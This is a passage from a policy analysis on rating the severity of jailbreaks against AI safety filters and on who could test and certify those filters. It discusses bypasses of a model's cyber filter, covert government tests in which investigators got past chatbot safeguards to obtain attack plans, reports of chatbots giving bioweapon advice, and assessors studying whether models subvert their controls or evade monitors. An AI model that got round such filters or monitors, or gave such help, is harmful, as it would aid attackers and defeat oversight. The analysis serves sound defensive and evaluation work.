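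The developer decides where danger starts, and after an embarrassing report it has a strong incentive to say that the bypass reached only the margin. Publishing the categories in advance would help. After the suspension, Anthropic published the detailed list behind its four groups of cyber requests, and the Amazon case is less clear under that list than the company suggested. The margin overlaps mainly with low-risk dual use, which includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Exploit development is high-risk dual use, which the filter is supposed to block, and the list makes no exception for exploits that weaker models can write.

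The list is also hard for a filter to apply. Finding vulnerabilities counts as low-risk if other models can find the same ones and high-risk if they can't, but nobody knows in advance what Fable 5 will find when a user asks it to check some code. An output filter could process the finding, but to classify it, the filter would also have to determine whether Kimi K2.7 would have found it. In practice a filter has to estimate the risk from the type of request, so it will block some routine work and let through some unusually valuable discoveries.

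### Narrow and universal bypasses

Anthropic divides bypasses that go beyond the margin into narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of them. A ransomware attacker has to break in, spread through the network, avoid detection and encrypt the files, and a bypass that helps with only one of these steps leaves the attacker to do the rest. Anthropic therefore usually rates narrow jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity.

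This is reasonable for most attackers, but not for a skilled group that already has everything except one exploit. A narrow bypass that reveals a single unknown flaw in widely used software could do more harm than a universal one that gives beginner's advice on everything.

"Universal" also has no fixed meaning. CNAS uses it for added text that works across many requests, possibly in unrelated domains, while Anthropic's definition requires only one class of harmful behaviour. FAR.AI has its own cut-off, and by that standard it found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had made the same model help with cyberattacks. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI tried only fixed combinations of known techniques.

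A bypass can also seem narrow because nobody has tried it on other tasks. On June 12, judging with confidence how broad Amazon's technique was would have required running it on dozens of different tasks and checking the answers, which is hard to do in 90 minutes.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after the redeployment. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations early access to strong models for cyberdefence. The draft has four axes:

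| Axis | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
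| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

The grader then works through these steps:

1. Score the capability gain. If it is zero, stop and rate the bypass CJS-0 (informational).
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the total into a provisional level, up to CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical).
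4. Raise the level if the total understates the real danger. The grader may never lower it.

Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, so each is several times as serious as the one below. It might raise a bypass's level if, for example, a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, no quick fix exists, or the bypass combines with other unfixed ones to create a greater risk.

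Capability gain depends on the quality of the output as well as its subject. If a jailbroken model produces 50 possible vulnerabilities and only two are real, an attacker needs expertise to pick them out, so the score goes down. Capability gain, the first axis, measures how much hacking knowledge the model supplies, while ease of weaponization, the third, measures how skilled the user must be at handling language models.

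Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software. In two of its three hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model could. The capability gain is large, so the grader goes on to score the other axes. In the third case, a present-day model does essentially the same thing, but every scanner now detects the flaw. The capability gain is therefore zero, so the grader stops scoring and rates the bypass CJS-0.

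The example also shows why the scale needs a rule for raising levels. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability affects a huge number of computers. In 2021, a grader using only the sum could have underrated a bypass that revealed only Log4Shell. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers this case almost exactly.

The zero in the third case is less convincing. It is right for the output, because nobody gains from rediscovering Log4Shell, but a technique that gets a model to find a well-hidden old flaw might also get it to find new ones. A grader should try the technique on unfamiliar software before settling on zero.

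By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would also score zero for capability gain, so the event that took Fable 5 offline would get the lowest possible rating. The rule may still be right, but Anthropic wrote it just after arguing this position, so the details deserve checking.

### The choice of baseline

Every score for capability gain depends on a list of existing tools, and the draft leaves the choice of tools to the grader. The draft lists scanners, public exploit collections and comparable resources. Anthropic's June 30 post also includes weaker AI models, which make the largest difference.

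In September 2026, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli tested six models on 1,849 cyber prompts for Scale AI, which sells red-teaming (*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). The most permissive model, which anyone can download, gave usable offensive answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model did so for under 16%, and the two best did so for under 1%. An attacker blocked by one of those two could often get an answer from the downloadable model instead, so bypassing the better filter adds little for those requests.

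However, the 44% measures how often the model helps, not how good its help is compared with a stronger model's. An AI grader decided only whether each answer was offensive and specific enough to act on, so a beginner's exploit and an expert's could both pass. The baseline has to come from comparing the models' answers to the same task.

The zero rule could also let every company in an industry excuse the same failure. If five companies' models all leak the same dangerous instructions, each company can point to the other four and rate its own failure CJS-0. To prevent this, the baseline could include only what other models provide without a bypass. Anthropic claimed on June 12 that other models needed no bypass, but the draft scale doesn't make this a condition. A standard should also fix the list of tools on a stated date and give every model the same prompts and number of attempts. Otherwise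 a developer can keep trying weaker models until one happens to succeed.

A new downloadable model can quickly lower the score of an old bypass, so a CJS level is almost useless without a date. Such a change doesn't break the rule against lowering levels if that rule applies only within a single assessment, as the Log4Shell example implies.

### Adding up four scores

Adding scores can suit an exponential scale. If the risk is the product of capability gain, breadth, ease and discoverability, its logarithm is the sum of theirs:

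log(*g* × *b* × *e* × *d*) = log *g* + log *b* + log *e* + log *d*

This works only if one more point on any axis multiplies the risk by the same amount. Nothing guarantees that moving from "many retries" to "a few retries" matters as much as moving from a beginner's output to an expert's. To see what can go wrong, suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4 and that each point doubles the risk:

| Invented bypass | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum |
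|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompt that helps beginners slightly | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Confidential technique that gives expert-level help | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The first bypass scores three points higher, so it is rated eight times as serious. It may well need the faster response, because people are already using it. But the second is evidence of a much worse failure by the filter, and its score would rise to 14 if the technique leaked. The grader could raise the second bypass's level but not lower the first's.

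Another problem is that the discoverability axis gives a technique a score of zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A developer can therefore lower a finding's severity rating by getting the reporter to sign a confidentiality agreement, even though somebody else may find the same technique a week later. The axis would be fairer if it measured how hard the technique is to find again.

Publishing two numbers would solve much of this. Anthropic already separates the two axes for what an attacker gains from the two for how soon the bypass could become a problem. A number based on the first pair could show how badly the filter failed, and one based on the second could show how quickly the developer has to act.

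The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a model, scores software security flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores and now uses a method that also considers whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. A jailbreak score also needs context, because the same bypass is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

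### Whether the scale works for biology

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend shared grading to other catastrophic risks. Discoverability would carry over easily to biology, but the other axes would need work.

Capability gain is harder to judge in biology than in cybersecurity, according to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. An AI can write exploit code and run it at once, so a tester can see whether it works. Biological harm requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and no responsible tester would check a pathogen design by making it. SecureBio expects danger to emerge along a spectrum of uplift rather than at a clear threshold. A grader could give the jailbroken model biology tests, such as troubleshooting a lab procedure, and compare its scores with those of the best model already available. The grader still would not know whether a model with higher scores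 makes anyone more dangerous in a real laboratory.

Ease of weaponization would become ambiguous if the scale were applied to biology. A user who has mastered the prompting may be minutes from a working cyberattack, but in biology the lab work could still take months even if the prompting were effortless. If the axis included the lab work, nearly every biology bypass would get a low score, including the worst ones. Anthropic says it intends the axis to measure skill with language models, so a biology version should put laboratory difficulty under capability gain, which would measure how much of that difficulty the model removes.

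Breadth could mislead in biology for the same reason as in cybersecurity, since a skilled group may need help with only one step.

The levels would need new meanings for biology, where a "high" may need a stronger response than a "high" in cybersecurity. The danger from Log4Shell has fallen as companies have patched the flaw, but nobody can protect the human population against a new pathogen as quickly. SecureBio also stresses that biological threats replicate themselves and favour the attacker.

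### Who should do the grading

Developers have a reason to understate their failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers advertise how well their models withstand outside red teams, so admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release, and he and Barton-Cooper report that developers dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables for repairs.

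The rule against lowering levels gives limited protection. It stops a manager from lowering a provisional rating, but the same company chose the four scores that produced the rating, and a zero for capability gain makes the other scores irrelevant.

Working with other companies doesn't fully solve this. Amazon reported the Fable 5 bypass, sells access to the model through its cloud service, and is helping to write the scale. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and suggests that it be hosted by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies are also represented among the founding members.

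CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) make the assessment through a standing process. They would reproduce each bypass, try variations on it and run it against other companies' models. In June, that comparison came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the result. But government graders have interests as well. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the NSA uses Mythos for its own cyberattacks, and officials who have already shut down a model may be reluctant to rate their reason for doing so as trivial.

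Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a near-term compromise. The developer would publish its rubric and grade the report, and the reporter could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and overrulings would appear in published statistics. This seems workable even for a small developer, and it would make systematic undergrading visible. It would have been too slow on June 12, when the company and the government needed an answer the same day.

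### Revisions and rivals since July

The CJS scale has competitors. CNAS published its own proposal on June 26, four days before Anthropic outlined its four criteria. Scale AI grades whole conversations and combines what the user asked for with how much closer the answer brought them to causing harm. The main differences are:

| What the grader considers | CJS draft | CNAS | Scale AI |
|---|---|---|---|
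| Danger of the help obtained | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability uplift |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth | Universality | – |
| Long conversations and agent tasks | – | Depth | Scores the conversation as a whole |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | – | Part of uplift |
| How many people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | – |
| What the user asked for | – | – | Request posture |

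The CNAS depth axis fills a gap in the CJS draft, which has no axis to distinguish a bypass that works for a single question from one that works for an agent task. A bypass that works for one answer and then fails is of little use to someone running an agent for hours. The UK institute's work on Fable 5 took hours for single questions and days for agent tasks.

The same event can receive different grades on different scales. Under Scale AI's rules, a defensive question can count as a failure if the model returns working attack code. The Amazon exploit could therefore be a failure under those rules, but a zero for capability gain would make it only informational on the CJS scale. Oathout and colleagues grade how the model handled the request, whereas Anthropic's draft measures whether the world became more dangerous. Both approaches are useful, but a company could choose whichever makes an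 incident look better.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The proposal moves the idea from one company's blog to an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the scale would still belong to the companies that own the models.

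In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A developer therefore can't use it to predict whether officials would treat another bypass like Amazon's as grounds for suspension.

Agreeing on a bypass's score would not fully settle how to respond to it. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. CNAS lists possible government responses that range from a patch to identity checks to cutting off public access. Neither Anthropic nor CNAS assigns these responses to particular levels, so a company and a government could agree that a bypass was CJS-2 and still disagree about whether to switch off the model.

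## Who could test and certify filters

In June 2026, the public could judge how serious the Fable 5 bypass was only from Anthropic's own tests. A certificate would have added an outside body's statement that a named version of the filter had met a stated requirement. No candidate has all five things it would need to issue one: access to the filter, the skill to attack it, an income that doesn't depend on the result, freedom to publish, and some way to make a developer act on a failure.

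### Developers and the testers they hire

Developers have the best access to their own filters. They can switch a filter off, read its scores on real traffic and retest it the same day. They also lose money when a filter fails a test, so an outside certifier can use their results but shouldn't rely on them alone.

Many developers hire outsiders before a launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has let outside teams test early versions of its models with their own methods since GPT-4. For GPT-5, those teams examined areas such as scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. These tests mostly measure what the model can do or tends to do, not whether a filter would stop someone from using those abilities.

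An expert hired by an AI company can also find a serious problem and have little influence over the solution, because the company decides what to change. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Star, reports that an AI company hired the Stanford microbiologist David Relman to test a chatbot before release, and that the chatbot told him how to plan a massacre. The company then added safeguards, but Relman considered them insufficient, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

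### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work in their offices with access like an employee's. Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories.

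METR's earlier work for Anthropic suggests that this can produce real disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from a set of July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions.

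Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there by invitation. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November:

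- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitors again.
- Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
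- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

None of these projects is about the filters that stop users from getting dangerous help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* focuses on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. METR's test of monitors comes closest, since monitors, like filters, can miss things and raise false alarms, but the attacker in that test is a misbehaving model, not a customer. METR's recent work at Anthropic is about AI research and loss of control. Of the evaluators named in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), SecureBio has the most obviously relevant background for testing a biology filter.

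Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms, which are still a useful guide to what a filter tester would have to negotiate. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take complaints directly to that committee.

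*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction on Apollo. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can disclose the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. Letting testers explain their limits is a good rule for filters too, since "no universal jailbreak found" means little if the tester couldn't switch the filter off.

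Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of what it promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. This could be a serious gap in a filter test, because engineers probably discuss known bypasses on Slack before anyone writes a formal report. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

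Money is less of a problem than one might expect. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies provide free access and computing. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either, but both still depend on developers inviting them back. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz writes that its project looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

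A filter certifier may not need as much access as these assessors want. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is inadequate, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is still using the model internally. That argument is strong for models that might misbehave but weaker for a filter on a public product, since outside attackers encounter only the released version. The tester mainly needs that version, its scores, a way to switch the filter off and a base model that complies with every request.

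That last item should stay on the developer's own systems, because hackers target testers too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March, and that they probed its systems in May and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute has the strongest public record of breaking safeguards, including those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need developers as clients, but it does need their cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report described in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The decision caused concern in the British government, but the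 institute couldn't overrule it. If developers can refuse testing, a certifier will tend to test the products whose developers expect them to pass.

In the US, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which showed in June that it can force a model offline. But the Center for AI Safety reports that officials told CAISI that month to stop publishing its evaluations. A government can act on unpublished results, but customers can't use them to choose a product, and other researchers can't check them.

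Public research bodies are freer to publish. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre needed no permission to build the GuardBench benchmark, mostly because it tested models that anyone can download. The Centre would need the developer's help to test a filter built into a commercial product.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found a way to test commercial products without asking. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports on covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) gives the procedure:

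1. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid.
2. It used usage statistics to pick the four most popular AI platforms as of April 2026.
3. It assigned each platform to one scenario at random, so each scenario had two.
4. Investigators tried to obtain a plan, and succeeded on all four platforms in under 12 hours each.

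*Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) says that the investigators had to get past the platforms' safeguards. The resulting plans included specific targets, times and methods, and GAO called them "verified, feasible attacks".

Only covert testing hides the tester's identity from the developer, so the developer can't supply a better-protected version or watch the account more closely. GAO also reports to Congress, which makes its findings hard for the industry to ignore, although GAO can't order a company to change anything.

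The exercise is limited as a filter test, though, because it measured whole products rather than their filters. Buyers can't use the results to compare platforms, since GAO identifies them only as A to D and two faced a different scenario from the other two. The tests also came before Fable 5 and its larger safety margin. Showing uplift would also require giving the same task to people who had only a search engine.

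### Certification firms and ISO/IEC 42001

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM already hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to the think tank CEPA. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. To be certified, a company must assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

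ISO doesn't inspect anyone. The system has three levels:

- A private certification firm audits the AI company against ISO/IEC 42001.
- The certification firm has to meet a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which covers how such firms audit and certify.
- A national accreditation body checks the certification firm. In January 2026, the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution, the first firm under its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001.

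None of this measures how well a filter works. Suppose a company finds that its filter misses 30% of requests for help with malware, and its managers record the figure, assign someone to watch it and accept the risk for now. An auditor could find nothing wrong with that process, yet would fail a company that had a much better filter but no paperwork. CEPA makes the same point about products in general, saying that the certificate doesn't guarantee that Claude can't be misused.

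Certificates for management systems normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year. That schedule makes sense for a company's procedures, but a filter can change within months. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter about two months after launch.

The certificate still has some value for a filter customer. Many of the failures described earlier, such as updating a base model without checking the probe's threshold, come more from poor management than from poor classifiers. An audit could check that someone is responsible for retesting, but it can't replace testing the filter.

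The same international system could support filter certificates. Other ISO standards already cover the competence of testing laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025) and firms that certify products (ISO/IEC 17065). However, an accredited laboratory needs an agreed test method, and the field does not have one.

### Licensed verification organisations

Some US lawmakers want states to license private verification organisations, which would set or apply safety requirements and check AI developers against them. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve such organisations and given the developers they certified a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Virginia has taken the more cautious route of studying verification organisations.

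Legal protection would give developers a strong reason to get certified, which a voluntary scheme might not. It would also make a bad certificate more damaging, since people harmed by a product might lose their claim because a verifier was careless. The protection should therefore cover only the versions, uses and harms that the verifier tested.

The main danger is that developers will choose and pay their own verifiers, and verifiers will compete for their business by being lenient. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence of this problem. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the real figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and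 had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less.

A filter's performance is harder to measure than a chimney's emissions, so verifiers would be more likely to make honest mistakes, and a dishonest result would be easier to pass off as one. But the remedy would be easy to apply to filters. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the state could assign the verifier and have a second team repeat some of the attacks.

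### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Access | Relevant skill | Who pays | Freedom to publish | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full | High | The developer | Chooses what to release | Can fix or withdraw the product |
| Hired tester | Set by contract | Can be very high | The developer | Set by contract | None |
| Embedded assessor | Deep, within an agreed scope | High, but mostly on models' own behaviour | Often the assessor's funders | Yes, with redactions | Publicity and appeals to executives or the board |
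| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | High | Taxpayers | Publishes many results | Can't compel developers |
| CAISI | By agreement | High | Taxpayers | Reportedly told to stop | Its department can restrict exports |
| GAO | Same as a customer's | Consults experts | Taxpayers | Yes | Reports to Congress |
| Joint Research Centre | Mostly downloadable models | High on benchmarks | Taxpayers | Yes | None over developers |
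| Certification firm | Records and staff interviews | Auditing management | The audited company | Mainly the certificate | Can withdraw the certificate |
| Licensed verification organisation | Depends on the law | Depends on the licence | Probably developers | Depends on the law | Could end legal protection |

Different organizations should probably test different kinds of filters. For ordinary content moderation, accredited laboratories could run a shared test, while a public research body keeps the test items private and replaces them over time. Testing filters that guard against biological or cyber attacks requires skilled attackers and tight security, so a government institute or embedded assessor is a better choice. In both cases, someone should occasionally test the product covertly, as GAO did, to check that customers get the filter that passed.

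### What the law requires

EU law comes closest to requiring a filter test. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that the Act sets out broad risks without specifying which technical tests count as evidence. The Act also sets no maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate for filters.

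Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. A company that sells only a small guard model has no duties under Article 55, even if hundreds of products depend on that model.

The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, will not help soon, since the EU has postponed many of them to 2027 and 2028. In July 2026, European standards bodies published the first standard meant to help companies comply with the Act. Once the Commission recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standard covers how a provider organises and documents quality control, so it has much the same limitation as ISO/IEC 42001.

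The US has no general federal requirement to test filters. CEPA describes a mixture of existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. The guidance includes a risk management framework from the standards agency NIST, but there is no official certificate for following it. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge leaves the company to decide what the auditor examines. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any.

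A developer could therefore comply with the law in either place without ever measuring its filter separately from its base model.

### What a certificate could contain

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* offers a structure for the evidence. It has five steps, which would apply to a biology filter roughly as follows:

1. State the requirement, including which attackers the developer has in mind. "The product is safe" is too vague. "A novice with a month to spare can't get detailed help with a listed pathogen" is something a red team can test.
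2. Describe all the safeguards, including those that keep people out (such as identity checks) and those that keep the filter effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are good enough, using red teams, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Third parties should either produce some of this evidence or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and give outsiders the reasoning to criticise.

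The institute also provides a template with specific questions for developers. This is a sensible way to build a case for one product. But each developer writes its own requirement, so a company with a lenient requirement can complete all five steps and look as good as a company with a strict one.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations, the first two of which would make companies' results comparable. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with false alarms on harmless prompts. They would also report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they are bypassed.

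The third recommendation is to judge each major deployment separately. In the case of Fable 5, the general public, verified life scientists and the organisations with Mythos 5 all use closely related models with different safeguards, so a single certificate for "the model" would be wrong for at least two of these groups.

The next two recommendations would keep the requirements up to date. Developers would specify how safeguards must get stronger as a model's biological uplift increases, even within one official risk tier, and report how they reassess safeguards after new findings. The last two would protect legitimate science. Developers would give vetted researchers special access as models become more useful to them, and add other oversight when they relax restrictions.

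GovAI also sketches combined "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is protected against different kinds of attacker. A single level would be convenient for buyers, but results need to be combined carefully because an attacker will use the weakest route. A strong filter shouldn't compensate for identity checks that anyone can get past. Emmerson and colleagues found a similar problem with averages. They tested 18 models on altered versions of harmful requests, and scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only the worst result for each request instead of the average.

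Combining these proposals with the statistical points made earlier, a certificate might look like this. All the entries are invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filter | Version 3.2 at a threshold of 0.4 |
| Deployment | Public app and API, but not the version for verified biologists |
| Requirement | Novices can't get detailed help with listed biological weapons |
| Misses | None in 300 attacks that had defeated the base model, so under 1% for similar attacks |
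| Effort to break | 1,500 hours by 40 red-teamers, with no method that worked on 75% of 72 requests |
| False alarms | 12 of 20,000 harmless requests from real traffic (0.06%, with a 95% interval of 0.03% to 0.10%) |
| Untested | Images, and languages other than English |
| Tester | Assigned by the regulator and paid from a common fund |
| Expiry | Three months after testing, or on any change to the filter, threshold, policy or base model |

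FAR.AI's Minimal Standard could serve as an entry requirement. A product that falls to well-known jailbreaks isn't worth 1,500 hours of anyone's time.

### The case against certification

Critics can argue that a certificate will quickly go out of date. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse and that safeguards need continuous development. In the study by Piet and colleagues, an unchanged detector's miss rate started at 0.2% and rose by an average of about 0.6 percentage points a month. At that pace, a certificate for a miss rate under 1% would have become false after about six weeks.

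If certificates named the filter's version and an expiry date, nobody could present an old result as a current one. But a filter can fail before its certificate expires, and in this example a three-month certificate would have been wrong for half its term. Developers would also have to run automated tests between the full ones, and the certifier would need the right to suspend a certificate when a serious bypass appears. If a certificate covered only the exact version tested, developers who retrain every week would be permanently uncertified, so the certifier could extend it to minor updates that pass the automated tests.

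False assurance is harder to prevent. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their public dashboard of safety scores. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and participants rated their own understanding, so their actual understanding could be worse. People would probably misread a certificate in the same way. Someone who sees "certified against biological misuse" may assume the product is also safe for children.

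Precise wording and a list of what the tester left out should reduce the problem. Certifiers could also avoid general seals and letter grades, and make companies quote the requirement whenever they advertise the certificate. People will still remember an impressive logo more easily than a list of exclusions.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify and the field has no settled methods. This seems right for the risk Cotra is writing about, which is losing control of AI. Filters are an easier case. Two laboratories could check, and agree on, whether a filter blocks at least 99% of a specified set of attacks and at most 0.1% of a specified set of harmless requests. Certification could reasonably start with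 claims of this kind, and leave until later the claim that no skilled group could get useful help with a weapon, which is much closer to what Cotra has in mind.

The last objection is cost. At $100 an hour, the 1,736 hours of red-teaming on Anthropic's final filter system would cost about $174,000, before any bounties. Repeating it quarterly would cost nearly $700,000 a year. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but it could bankrupt a small company. CEPA warns that small vendors may already struggle to pay the consultants and auditors they need for ISO and European standards.

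Not every small company needs to pay for the full test. Many use a guard model that a larger company built, so a laboratory could test that model once and each customer would only need a shorter check of its own set-up. The requirement could also depend on the possible harm. A homework helper built on a weak model doesn't need 1,700 hours of attacks by biologists, but a model with dangerous biological abilities does, even if a small company releases it, because the danger doesn't depend on the company's revenue.

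### What antivirus testing got right and wrong

Independent laboratories have tested antivirus software for decades. It resembles safety filters in that it separates harmful items from harmless ones, its makers update it constantly, and criminals try to get past it.

Antivirus laboratories count false alarms as well as misses. For many years, Virus Bulletin gave its VB100 award only to products that detected every sample on a list of malware known to be circulating and raised no alarms on a collection of clean files. The laboratories also retest products because results go out of date. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, normally retests home products for Windows every two months and lists the product, version and test period with its results.

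Antivirus vendors and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008 after years of arguing over unfair comparisons. Ten years later it adopted a protocol under which testers announce a test, disclose their plan and give vendors a chance to comment. AMTSO checks whether a test followed the protocol but doesn't set a minimum detection rate, so laboratories can use different methods and still be open about them. A standard for AI filters could also start with rules for running and disclosing tests, before anyone agrees on an acceptable miss rate for cyber attacks.

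Certifiers have to guard against companies submitting a different version of a product from the one most customers use. In 2015 the antivirus testing laboratories AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and Virus Bulletin announced that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had sent them products with Bitdefender's detection engine switched on, although most of Qihoo's customers had a version with that engine switched off by default. The laboratories withdrew the company's awards for the year. An AI developer could do this more easily, because it runs the filter on its own servers and can recognise the tester's account. Filter testers should therefore run part of every test from ordinary accounts and compare the results with those from their known accounts.

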